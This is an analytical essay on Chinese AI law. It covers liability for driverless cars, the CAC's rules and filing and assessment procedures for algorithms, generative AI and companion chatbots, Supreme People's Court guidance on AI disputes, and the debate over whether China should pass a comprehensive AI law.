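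Neither text defines the motor vehicle party for a car without a driver. Under the present law it would most likely be the taxi company, which owns the car and runs it for profit. The draft keeps the term without adding the manufacturer to it. So the police could hold the carmaker responsible for the red light while the taxi company paid the cyclist's hospital bills. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) correctly describes the carmaker's new responsibility as limited to traffic violations, but readers who see only the headline could easily assume it covers compensation too.

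The cyclist could also claim from the carmaker if a defect in the car caused the crash. The general law on defective products already allows this, and the draft refers to the same liability. But the draft provides no test for whether running one red light is enough to show that a driving system is defective, and the company would hold the data that might settle the question. The police could retrieve that data, but the chapter gives the cyclist no right to see it.

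Two further points remain open:

- If the taxi had hit another car, compensation beyond the insurance would depend on fault. The draft does not explain whether a fault in the driving system counts against the taxi company, which may have done everything correctly.
- A third company often supplies the driving software. The draft holds only the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations, and they would have to recover the cost from the supplier by contract.

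Nor does the chapter deal with criminal liability, which could arise if the cyclist died.

### Why the traffic bill moved ahead of AI

The traffic bill had a defined subject, a ministry in charge and an existing law to amend, while no public document identified any of these for AI legislation. All three probably helped the bill, but other projects from 2026 suggest that some mattered more than others.

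Having an existing statute to amend seems to matter least. The bills against cross-border corruption and cyberbullying had no earlier statute, yet both moved quickly. An existing statute does have one advantage, because it lets drafters add a chapter on automated cars and leave the courts, the police and the insurance system to work as before. For an AI law, drafters would have to decide which institutions it would rely on.

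A law can give clearer guidance when it covers a well-defined object. The traffic bill applies to vehicles that do all the driving, and a testing body can check whether a given model fits. AI includes medical software, chatbots and factory robots, and a definition broad enough for all of them gives little guidance on who should do what. However, the airspace regulations also have a clear object, and they fell behind the traffic bill despite having a published draft as early as 2023.

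Having one ministry in charge is probably the best single explanation for why some bills move faster than others. The State Council's plan names the Ministry of Public Security as drafter of the traffic bill, and that ministry already licenses drivers, registers vehicles and fines offenders. The bills on corruption and cyberbullying likewise came from a body that wanted the law and would enforce it. In contrast, civilian and military authorities divide control of airspace, and several ministries and agencies have a claim to regulate AI. But a lead body does not guarantee speed, as the long wait for a telecommunications law shows.

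The Ministry of Public Security had published a version of the traffic bill for comment in March 2021, five years before He Rong's statement. That version, which had a single article on automated driving, would have left the authorities to divide responsibility between the driver and the developer of the driving system. The bill's approach to responsibility had changed by the time it reached the legislature, five months after the statement.

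Commercial pressure may also have helped. According to Caixin, companies need a national framework before they can deploy self-driving cars on public roads at scale. Developers of most other AI products can already sell their services under existing rules, so they don't need to wait for a new statute.

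## The rules that already govern AI in China

A company that offers a chatbot or an AI video editor to the public in China must already follow many rules. Three national laws on networks and data apply to it as they do to any online business. Under those laws, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency in charge of online services, and other ministries have written rules for particular kinds of AI since 2022. Courts decide who pays for harm, mostly under ordinary civil law. In its September 2026 guidance on such cases, the Supreme People's Court asked judges to make full use of existing laws.

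### The laws on networks and data

An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no specific duties on companies. It probably matters most because it gives agencies a firmer statutory basis for their own AI rules. The higher fines in the same amendment matter more to companies. A network operator whose security failures have the most serious consequences can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million US dollars), ten times the old maximum.

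The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers anyone who stores or processes data in China. Companies must protect data according to its importance, and those that hold data the authorities class as "important" must carry out regular risk assessments. The maximum fine is 10 million yuan.

The Personal Information Protection Law followed on 1 November 2021 and affects AI companies most directly. A company needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information, including to train a model. If it uses software to make decisions about people, it must make the process transparent and may not charge some customers unreasonably more than others. People can refuse a decision made by software alone if it significantly affects them. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. If someone sues, the company has to prove that it was not at fault, as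 the law professor Zhang Li pointed out in a Legal Daily interview about companion robots.

The State Council's regulations, which rank between these laws and the ministries' rules, contain very little about AI. The regulation on network data security, in force since January 2025, has one article on AI, which requires providers of generative AI to manage their training data securely.

### Rules for particular kinds of AI

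Most of the detailed duties are in six documents. Four are departmental rules, and the other two are normative documents, which are official circulars that rank lower still and cannot create penalties.

| Subject | In force | Rank | Whom it covers | Central duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Departmental rule | Services that use algorithms to select, rank or push content, or to dispatch work | File influential algorithms; let users switch off personalisation |
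| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Departmental rule | Services that make or alter media with AI, and their technology suppliers | Label the media; check users' identities; have users get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Departmental rule | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; prevent illegal output; pass a security assessment |
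| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Normative document | Services that generate content and platforms that spread it | Add visible and hidden labels |
| AI ethics review | 2 April 2026 | Normative document, on trial | Universities, institutes and companies whose AI research carries ethical risks | Put projects before an ethics committee |
| Human-like interactive services | 15 July 2026 | Departmental rule | Services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction | Prevent dependence; protect minors |

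The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis are broader than their names suggest. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey for the law firm Han Kun, Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) count search filters and work-dispatch systems as "recommendation" algorithms, along with news feeds and short-video apps. They note that the deep synthesis rules can cover AI dubbing and virtual idols, and bind both the supplier of the technology and the company that runs the app.

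The generative AI rules apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a model, and a company can use one internally, without going through the security assessment. The rules therefore give the regulator little control over a model that its developer never releases.

Under the labelling measures, a user must be able to see or hear that AI made a picture, video or voice. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code. When someone uploads the file, the platform checks for that label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares the use of AI, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The system works best when users are honest,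 because the platform must rely on its own detection if someone removes the metadata and doesn't declare the use of AI.

Ethics review starts earlier, during research. Since December 2023, China's general measures on science and technology ethics have required outside experts to re-examine some AI projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety is at stake. Ten government departments have also jointly issued ethics measures for AI, which Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe as turning abstract principles into checkable procedures.

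The rules on human-like services are the newest of the four departmental rules. Five bodies issued them on 10 April 2026 as joint order No. 21, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Southern Metropolis Daily's *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026) calls them China's first dedicated "legislation" on the subject, an example of Chinese writers using the word loosely.

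The rules differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. The rules on recommendation algorithms set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or for refusing to correct a fault. The State Council generally caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if a breach has harmed people's lives, health or financial security. The deep synthesis and generative AI rules mostly leave penalties to higher-ranking laws and regulations.

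A large company would hardly notice a fine of 100,000 yuan, but losing the right to operate is much more serious. The CAC often uses its power to take that right away. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it took action against more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and agents.

Regulators have also begun to address newer products. In 2026 the CAC sought comments on draft rules for digital humans, meaning computer-generated presenters and similar figures, and the industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots. China also has implementation guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Raymond Sun, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, May 2026). Such guidelines steer companies and ministries but do not carry fines. An agent that produces text or images for the public is also subject to the generative AI rules, but those were designed for content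 and offer little help when an agent spends a user's money or deletes files by mistake.

### How a company files an algorithm

Filing is compulsory for algorithms with what the rules call "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase comes from earlier rules on online services and covers forums, live streaming, short videos and anything else that gives the public a channel for expression or could move people to act. The CAC interprets it broadly, and a company with a chatbot for the general public should assume that it qualifies. The steps are:

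1. The company registers on the CAC's online filing system and names the people responsible for algorithm security.
2. Within ten working days of starting the service, it submits the type of algorithm, where it uses it, a self-assessment report and a short description for the public.
3. The CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number or to refuse with reasons. It publishes the filings it accepts.
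4. The company displays the number on its website or app. If the main details change, it updates the filing within ten working days.

This procedure mostly gives the regulator information. The company explains how its algorithm works and can change it as long as it reports the change.

### How the regulator assesses a generative AI service

The security assessment is much more demanding, and a company has to complete it before launch:

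1. The company checks its training data and tests the model. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with 31 kinds of risk to test for, from undermining "core socialist values" to discrimination and breach of copyright. A national standard with the same general approach followed in November 2025.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for annotating data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions.
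3. The provincial office examines the documents and tests the model itself. It can send the company back to make changes.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and adds the service to a public list.
5. After launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number, and continues to monitor what the model produces.

Under the 2024 document, human reviewers must check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system and history, a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics.

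An app that uses another company's approved model takes a shorter route and registers with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 services on the full list and another 105 apps or functions registered through the shorter route. The full list had passed 600 by November 2025 and has continued to grow. In July 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily reported that seven models that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing.

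A company cannot lawfully offer its service to the public until the CAC accepts its application, so the procedure has nearly the same effect as a licence. Officials call it a "filing", possibly because a ministry cannot create a new licence on its own.

### What the Supreme People's Court told judges

None of these rules specifies who must compensate an injured person. The Supreme People's Court addressed this question on 7 September 2026 with 24 articles of guidance for judges. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance is a judicial policy document, which ranks below the court's formal interpretations of the law. It creates no new law, but lower courts will follow it in practice.

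The court sorts cases by the kind of harm and applies the existing law to each:

| Type of case | What the injured person has to prove |
|---|---|
| A physical product containing AI, such as an automated car | That a defect in the product caused the harm; the maker's fault does not matter |
| Misuse of personal information | The misuse and the harm; the company then has to prove that it was not at fault |
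| Most other cases, including what a chatbot writes | That the company or user was at fault |

The general rule, in the last row, favours developers. According to Sarah Zhao, the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability while the industry is young. China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports the same argument from Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University. But someone harmed by an AI system can rarely see how it works, so fault is hard to prove. The court lists factors for judges to consider, including how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions were technically possible, and whether the user could foresee the harm.

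It adds a more concrete test for chatbots. A provider is liable if its model produces something that damages a person's reputation or privacy and the provider fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. The notice must include initial evidence and the sender's real identity. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told CCTV that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every answer in advance, but can act once they know about a problem. Users who deliberately prompt a model to produce such content are liable themselves.

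Chinese courts developed this approach for websites, where the victim can usually find the offending post. A chatbot's answers go to one user at a time, so a person it defames may never see them. Notice therefore protects people less well against chatbots than it did on social media, though they still have a remedy once they find out.

Two earlier judgments show how much a provider's liability depends on the facts. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, as Liang describes. The court did not treat the promise as binding the company and found no fault in how it had run the service. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) contrasts that case with another, in which a model made up criminal charges and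 the court held the provider liable.

A person with evidence that someone has put their face into a pornographic deepfake video can ask for an injunction without waiting for a full trial. The judge can order the user to stop and the platform or AI provider to take measures, Si Yanli, Zhou's deputy, told China Youth Daily.

The court also says that developers may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement has to produce evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. That gives companies a good reason to keep records, even where no regulator asks for them.

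Reports of the guidance on road accidents vary. Shen says that the driver, manufacturer and seller "will share the liability" for accidents involving cars with driver assistance. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) is more precise, and limits shared liability to accidents caused jointly by a vehicle defect and the driver's fault. The carmaker would probably not be liable if the only cause was the driver ignoring the road. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in Legal Daily that judges deciding whether an AI product is defective should consider its purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi could use those factors to argue that the car was defective.

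The judges left open whether copyright protects AI-generated work and whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that opinions had differed too widely during drafting. The court plans to guide judges with example cases for now and to set rules later.

### A companion chatbot, from development to launch

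A Shanghai company has trained its own model and wants to sell a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. It expects 200,000 users a month. These are its main tasks, roughly in order:

1. Check which rules apply. Companion services come under the 2026 rules on human-like interaction as well as the general ones for generative AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises their scope in English.
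2. Arrange an ethics review. A product that works on people's emotions is an obvious candidate, and Zhang Li told Legal Daily that companies should complete the review before launch.
3. Deal with personal information. Users will tell the chatbot about their health and relationships, so the company must assess the privacy risks and record the result. In Zhang Li's view, it needs separate consent before it trains the model on these conversations, and a general clause in the user agreement is not enough.
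4. Pass the security assessment for generative AI, through the CAC's Shanghai office.
5. File the algorithm with the CAC.
6. Label the output and tell users that they are talking to AI. Hidden labels go into any pictures or audio files the chatbot makes.
7. Keep minors away from virtual partners and relatives, which the rules ban for them altogether.
8. Submit a further security assessment to the Shanghai office. The thresholds are 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month, Southern Metropolis Daily reports, so this company should prepare the assessment early.
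9. Monitor users after launch. If someone seems to be growing too dependent, the company must remind them with a pop-up or something equally noticeable that AI is producing the conversation, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). It also has to handle complaints and act on notices from people whose rights the chatbot has infringed.

The CAC and its Shanghai office would do most of the checking. The industry ministry, the police, the market regulator and the economic planning agency also issued the companion rules, and each can act within its own field. The company may also be able to test new features in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment that the rules encourage, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

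Some of the company's questions would still have no clear answer, starting with where companionship begins. Customer service, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they do not offer continuing emotional interaction, but people also confide in general chatbots. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, calls this "functional drift" and doubts that regulators can rely on the type of service to decide which products the rules cover. If the Shanghai company sold the same model as a homework helper, the model might fall outside the companion rules until users began to treat it as a friend.

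It is also unclear how much attachment is too much. The rules forbid providers from excessively flattering users or inducing emotional dependence, and Zhang Ying asks how a company could put such bans into practice. Companion apps make money when people come back every day, so regulators and companies could easily disagree about whether a daily user is satisfied or dependent.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find that the rules do not make clear enough who counts as a provider. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter if the Shanghai company rented its model from another developer. They also think the rules identify vulnerable people too narrowly and should take a user's mental state into account. A depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk from a virtual partner than many teenagers.

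Liability is the most serious gap. Suppose a user harms himself after weeks of conversation with the chatbot. The court's notice rule protects personal rights, which under Chinese law include life and health, but a notice would come too late to help him. His family would have to prove that the company was at fault, as in an ordinary claim. A judge would probably ask whether the company had seen warning signs and followed the companion rules, and breaking those rules would count heavily against it. The law does not specify how far following them should protect the company.

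The answer could also change if the company put the same chatbot inside a robot. Legal Daily reported that one manufacturer took more than 13,000 orders for a lifelike model in June 2026, before the companion rules were in force. If the robot fell on its owner, product liability would apply and the family would not have to prove fault. If it talked its owner into self-harm, the family could argue that the conversation was part of a defective product, while the company would argue that it was generated content and that the family had to prove fault.

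## Whether China should pass one comprehensive AI law

Chinese legal scholars largely agree that existing rules leave gaps, such as how to handle harm caused by what a chatbot says. They disagree about whether filling these gaps requires a national AI law, and partly about what such a law would be. Supporters of "comprehensive" legislation can have very different texts in mind.

### Four meanings of "comprehensive"

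Legislation is comprehensive if it covers AI as a whole instead of one technology or use. The word implies nothing about how long or strict the text will be, and it could describe any of these:

| Form | What it would do | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed code | Put most duties, procedures and penalties for AI in one text | The European Union's AI Act |
| Framework law | Set principles and divide up responsibilities, leaving most detail to other rules | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
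| Promotion law | Commit the state to supporting the industry, with few duties for companies | Shenzhen's AI regulation |
| Package of statutes | Divide the subject among several laws meant to work together | China's three laws on networks and data |

Few scholars who want a law are asking for a detailed code. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, which led work on one of the expert drafts, prefers a framework. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), she proposes a law in the style of "general provisions", the opening part of China's Civil Code, which sets principles for the rest of the code. Her law would aim to promote development, and the legislature would improve it step by step.

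Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, also described a two-part framework to Legal Daily. The first part would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must take seriously. The second would establish who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

Support for the industry is usually only one part of a proposed law. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed research institute, wants one law that both promotes and manages AI, in "broad rather than detailed" terms. Cheng's essay appears in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium of short essays by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and other specialists. The clearest proposal for a package of laws comes from Hu Ming and Hong Tao of Zhejiang University. Their paper *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* (2024) proposes a basic law with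 an industry promotion law and a technical standards law as its branches.

The official wording suggests a framework law supplemented by narrower rules, but it is not conclusive, because the Chinese word for legislation, *lifa*, can mean one law, several laws or the activity of making them. Wang Ruomeng's statement of 3 November, as Caixin reported it, separated "basic and comprehensive" legislation from narrower legislation on subjects such as data and algorithms. A detailed code would leave little for the narrower legislation to cover. The State Council's May plan makes the same division and adds property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security to the narrower subjects.

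Some officials do speak of an "AI law". *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, attributes the term to Jiang Yi, the planning agency's spokesman, in both its headline and its text, which makes it more likely that he used it on 31 July. In November Liu Taizong, who heads the economic crime department of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, promised that prosecutors would help advance legal frameworks "such as the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). Neither report describes the law's contents. A short framework statute would also be an AI law, so these remarks are compatible with Wang's.

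Zheng Zhifeng, the law professor who commented on the traffic bill, warns in the 2024 symposium against confusing an AI law, which is a single statute, with AI legislation, which is everything China enacts on the subject. He thinks nobody should expect one statute to solve all the industry's problems, since even the Civil Code leaves much to other laws.

### What a ministry cannot do by rule

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which led the other well-known expert draft, argues that the existing AI rules have too low a legal rank, and that this limits what they cover and which tools regulators can use.

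The main limits on ministries' rules come from two statutes. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, a ministry may not reduce people's rights, add to their duties or expand its own powers. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, if a law or administrative regulation already punishes some conduct, a ministry can fill in the details within the range of penalties already set. If none does, the ministry can introduce only warnings, public criticism or fines up to the State Council's cap.

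| Instrument | New duties for companies | New licences | New penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | Yes | Any kind |
| Administrative regulation | Yes | Yes, where no law has dealt with the matter | Any kind except detention |
| Departmental rule | Only to implement something higher | No | Warning, public criticism or a capped fine |
| Normative document | No | No | None |

The limit on duties has not constrained regulators much. The generative AI rules, for example, cite the laws on networks, data and personal information as their basis. The limit on penalties also matters less where other laws apply. A chatbot company that misuses personal information faces the much higher fines in the Personal Information Protection Law.

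The gap appears when harmful conduct has little to do with data or network security. Suppose the Shanghai company with the companion chatbot designs it to make adults emotionally dependent, but keeps its network secure and handles their information lawfully. The companion rules forbid such a design, but there may be no higher law that punishes it directly. If so, a regulator relying on those rules alone could fine the company at most 200,000 yuan. Ordering a business to close also counts as a penalty, so the regulator could do that only if a law or an administrative regulation gave it the power.

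Zhou is therefore right about the limits, but they support rules of a higher rank, not specifically a law. The State Council could raise the fines and create a licence by administrative regulation, without a vote of the legislature. Xu Anbiao sits on the NPC Standing Committee and on the NPC committee that reviews bills. In March 2026 he told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times, that "at which level" and in what form to legislate still needed study.

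### Overlaps and gaps between agencies

NPC deputies proposed a comprehensive AI law in 2025, and Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, made a similar case a year later. He told 环球时报 that existing rules were "fragmented" because most responded to one problem at a time. In his view, China lacked a higher-ranking law with common principles, basic institutions and a clear division of powers.

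Companies told Cheng that they struggled to tell where the assessment of a large model ended and the ethics review began. The Shanghai company would probably answer some of the same questions more than once before launch. *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Wang Yi, 2026) finds that scattered rules produce duplicate supervision in some areas and none in others. *人工智能立法* (Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, 2024) lists uncertainty about who regulates AI as one of five defects in the present system.

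The rules are uneven partly because of who wrote them. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law points out in the symposium that the Cyberspace Administration's AI rules cover services because its powers are over online services. Surgical robots and self-driving cars are products, so other regulators oversee them. Han wants a law that covers both services and products, from development to use.

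Han, however, would exempt pure scientific research and regulate development only when the result is provided to others as a product or service. A developer could probably keep a powerful model for its own use without being covered by the law. The expert draft that Zhang describes would reach further, since it puts extra duties on foundation models above a certain level of capability.

A comprehensive law might not end the overlaps between regulators. Zhou wants it to name a single AI authority to avoid what Chinese writers call "nine dragons controlling the waters", meaning too many agencies in charge of one thing. But such a clause can turn out like the one in the Personal Information Protection Law, which makes the Cyberspace Administration the coordinator but leaves other departments responsible within their own fields. An AI law with the same formula would leave most of today's regulators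 in place. Cheng asks only that the law leave room for later reorganisation, which is more realistic but would do less for companies now.

Ministries can also coordinate without a law. Where their powers overlap, the Legislation Law requires them to issue joint rules or ask the State Council for a regulation. Five bodies issued the companion rules together, but companies still have to go through the separate procedures. A law could merge those procedures into one assessment, as Cheng recommends, but a State Council regulation could do the same.

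### Liability, training data and the police

Liability is a better reason for a statute. An injured person must normally prove fault, and only a law can create an exception. Such an exception would greatly help the family of a user who harmed himself after talking to a chatbot. The Supreme People's Court can advise judges on how to recognise fault, but neither it nor a ministry can create a new exception for AI.

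Even so, the legislature could do this with one clause in the Civil Code. And not all supporters of a statute want it for the sake of victims. Cheng thinks current rules put too much responsibility on companies that provide AI services, since they often have little control over a model that someone else built. Cheng wants the law to divide liability between the developer of the underlying model and those who build on it, exempt open-source models, and protect providers that remove harmful content after notice. The court adopted a version of this protection for providers in its September 2026 guidance, without a new statute.

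Training data is a more immediate concern for developers. Cheng's institute found that Chinese companies trained large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Domestic collections drew heavily on local government portals and major news sites, and developers could not easily obtain commercial data or the academic papers in CNKI, China's main research database. Cheng proposes a copyright exception that would let developers train on a work without permission or payment if the training transforms the work, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm its owner.

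A copyright exception for AI training may not require an AI law, though many writers assume it does. Since its last revision, the Copyright Law has allowed either a law or an administrative regulation to add exceptions, so the State Council could probably create one by regulation. The harder problem is disagreement over whether authors should be paid. The Supreme People's Court put off the question of training on copyrighted work, and drafters of an AI law would face the same dispute.

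The need to limit the state's own use of AI is probably the best reason for a statute, though it gets less attention than the industry's problems. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law wants strict limits on AI in law enforcement. He would also ban social scoring, systems that judge people by their faces or fingerprints, and emotion monitoring at work or in schools. A ministry can make rules only within its own powers, so the Cyberspace Administration is badly placed to restrain the police and cannot regulate how courts decide cases. A law could bind all of them. However, reports of He Rong's and Wang Ruomeng's statements mention no such limits, and a law written mainly to help the industry could easily leave them out.

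### The arguments for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng wants narrower rules first and a unified AI law later. He told Legal Daily that before writing the unified law, lawmakers need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the present rules and regulators work. He expects court cases and local experiments to provide experience for the national law. He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, made a similar suggestion to Global Times and gave Shenzhen's regulation as an example.

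Nobody can say when China has met Zhi's conditions. AI is still changing quickly, so a legislature that waits for a settled understanding could wait indefinitely. Local experiments will not answer every question either, because a city can test a subsidy or a procedure for road trials but cannot rewrite national liability rules as an experiment.

Supporters of a law reply that the text can be short and leave changing details to regulators. Zhang would have the authorities update the list of higher-risk systems as the technology develops. Zheng would leave unsettled subjects, such as property rights in data, for later statutes. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University were more confident in another essay in the symposium. They wrote in 2024 that the technical risks were becoming stable enough to classify, because newer models had not done anything far beyond what lawmakers had imagined.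 The spread of AI agents since then makes this look premature.

In response to the proposal for a short law, Zhi argues that industries differ so much that a law covering all of them risks becoming a set of empty principles. A framework law general enough to last may change little until ministries write the detailed rules, which they are already doing. Adding enough detail to change what companies do will make the law outdated sooner. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on a few provisions that need the rank of a law and are unlikely to date quickly, such as those on who bears the burden of proof and what the police may not do.

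Ding Xiaodong (2024), a law professor at Renmin University of China, doubts that AI should be the object of regulation. In *人工智能风险的法律规制*, he argues for supervising risk in each industry through existing legal relationships. The rules would apply to those who use AI or build it into a product. Model providers would regulate themselves, except on limited matters such as national security and major threats to public safety. Tort law would deal with harm that companies cause. He would treat public authorities separately.

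*AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) notes that many observers took the State Council's change of plan in 2025 as a pause, and also cites an argument by "X. Ding" against rushing into comprehensive legislation. This is almost certainly Ding Xiaodong, who was publishing the same argument that year.

The traffic bill shows that Ding's method can work well, since its drafters could fit automated cars into an existing law. Legislators could amend medical or financial law in a similar way. The method is weaker for a general-purpose model, which may both answer patients' questions and write companies' software. Cheng cites a British government white paper to argue that such models do not fit within any one regulator's remit. If their developers mostly regulate themselves, a fault in one model could affect many industries before any regulator was clearly responsible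 for it.

The essay *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), published in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, also objects to treating AI as uniform. It argues that anxiety about risk leads people to demand early, strict and all-round regulation without regard to what different systems can do. It wants the law to match a system's capability and judgement to the task it is given. This argument weighs against a strict code that treats every system alike, but much less against a framework law that leaves such distinctions to later rules.

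Competition with the United States is another reason for caution, and supporters of a law feel it as strongly as anyone. Cheng describes China as the leader among countries trying to catch up, and fears that uniform regulation would slow it down. Cheng worries most about small companies, because many know little about the present rules and equal duties would favour large firms. Zhang repeats a line attributed to Premier Li Qiang, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

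China already requires a security assessment before a company can launch a generative AI service. A comprehensive law could reduce the regulatory burden by removing duplicate checks or exempting small firms. The risk is that ministries would keep their existing procedures and add those in the new law, so companies have good reason to check what a bill repeals as well as what it introduces.

Disagreement between ministries is harder to document. It probably delayed the airspace regulations, but no ministry has publicly opposed an AI law. Disagreement could also be a reason to legislate, since the Standing Committee can divide powers between ministries that cannot agree. But the committee would probably need the Party leadership to settle the dispute first, and a bill submitted before then might only restate the existing division in vaguer terms.

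The legislature's staff seem to prefer a selective approach. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) reported on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex saw new priorities in the article but also continuity with earlier official thinking. A "tailored" approach would fit either a framework law or a series of narrower laws, but it would be difficult to reconcile with a detailed code.

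### Foreign laws as evidence

The EU's AI Act is the foreign law that Chinese authors cite most, both for and against a comprehensive law. The Act bans a few uses, puts demanding duties on "high-risk" systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Cheng cites it as evidence that a comprehensive law can be selective, since most duties apply only to high-risk systems and small firms get easier access to regulatory sandboxes. Wang Yi reports the criticism that its strict tiers make it harder for small firms to innovate, but still wants China to have a dedicated AI law.

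Other scholars draw narrower lessons from the EU's AI Act. Wang Tianfan (2024), in *人工智能监管的路径选择*, points to high costs and difficulties with technical standards, and recommends that China combine general rules with rules for particular sectors. Xu and Zhang recommend a similar structure but view the Act more favourably. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗?*, doubt that the Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because companies and governments adopt them as a common standard. They expect countries with strong AI industries to compete with their own rules. They also want China to have both general and special laws.

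Most of these papers were written in 2024, so they could draw on the text of the EU's AI Act but not on evidence of its effects. The Act entered into force that August and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is still little evidence, then, of what those duties cost companies in practice. Opponents of a detailed code can reasonably cite the proposed delay, since the EU had trouble preparing the standards companies would need to comply.

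Some of the other foreign evidence is outdated or incomplete. Cheng praises President Biden's 2023 executive order for limiting its reporting duties to the most capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Cheng also writes that companies in an EU sandbox may train AI on personal data collected for other purposes, without users' consent, but the Act allows this only for certain projects in the public interest and under strict conditions.

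South Korea's AI Basic Act would be a more useful comparison for a Chinese framework law, but the 2024 articles appeared too early to include it. The Korean legislature passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties for "high-impact" AI and a requirement to label generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which had not ended by early December 2026. South Korea has shown that a country with a large technology industry can pass a short law with light penalties, but it is too early to tell whether such a law changes what companies do.

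## Innovation and risk control as the law's two aims

Xinhua's report of He Rong's pledge names two aims, encouraging innovation and guarding against risks. These aims are often paired, so readers can infer little from them about what a law would do. Earlier laws with similar wording are a better guide, as is the amount of detail officials give about each risk.

### Where the official phrases come from

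"Healthy development" means growth within limits set by the state, and officials use the phrase both when they tighten control and when they relax it. In 2021 Party leaders called for the healthy development of internet platforms while regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. A year later Party leaders used nearly the same words to reassure investors that the regulatory campaign was ending.

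At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for the "healthy and orderly development" of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The next month the State Council put "healthy development" in its legislative plan and dropped the draft AI law.

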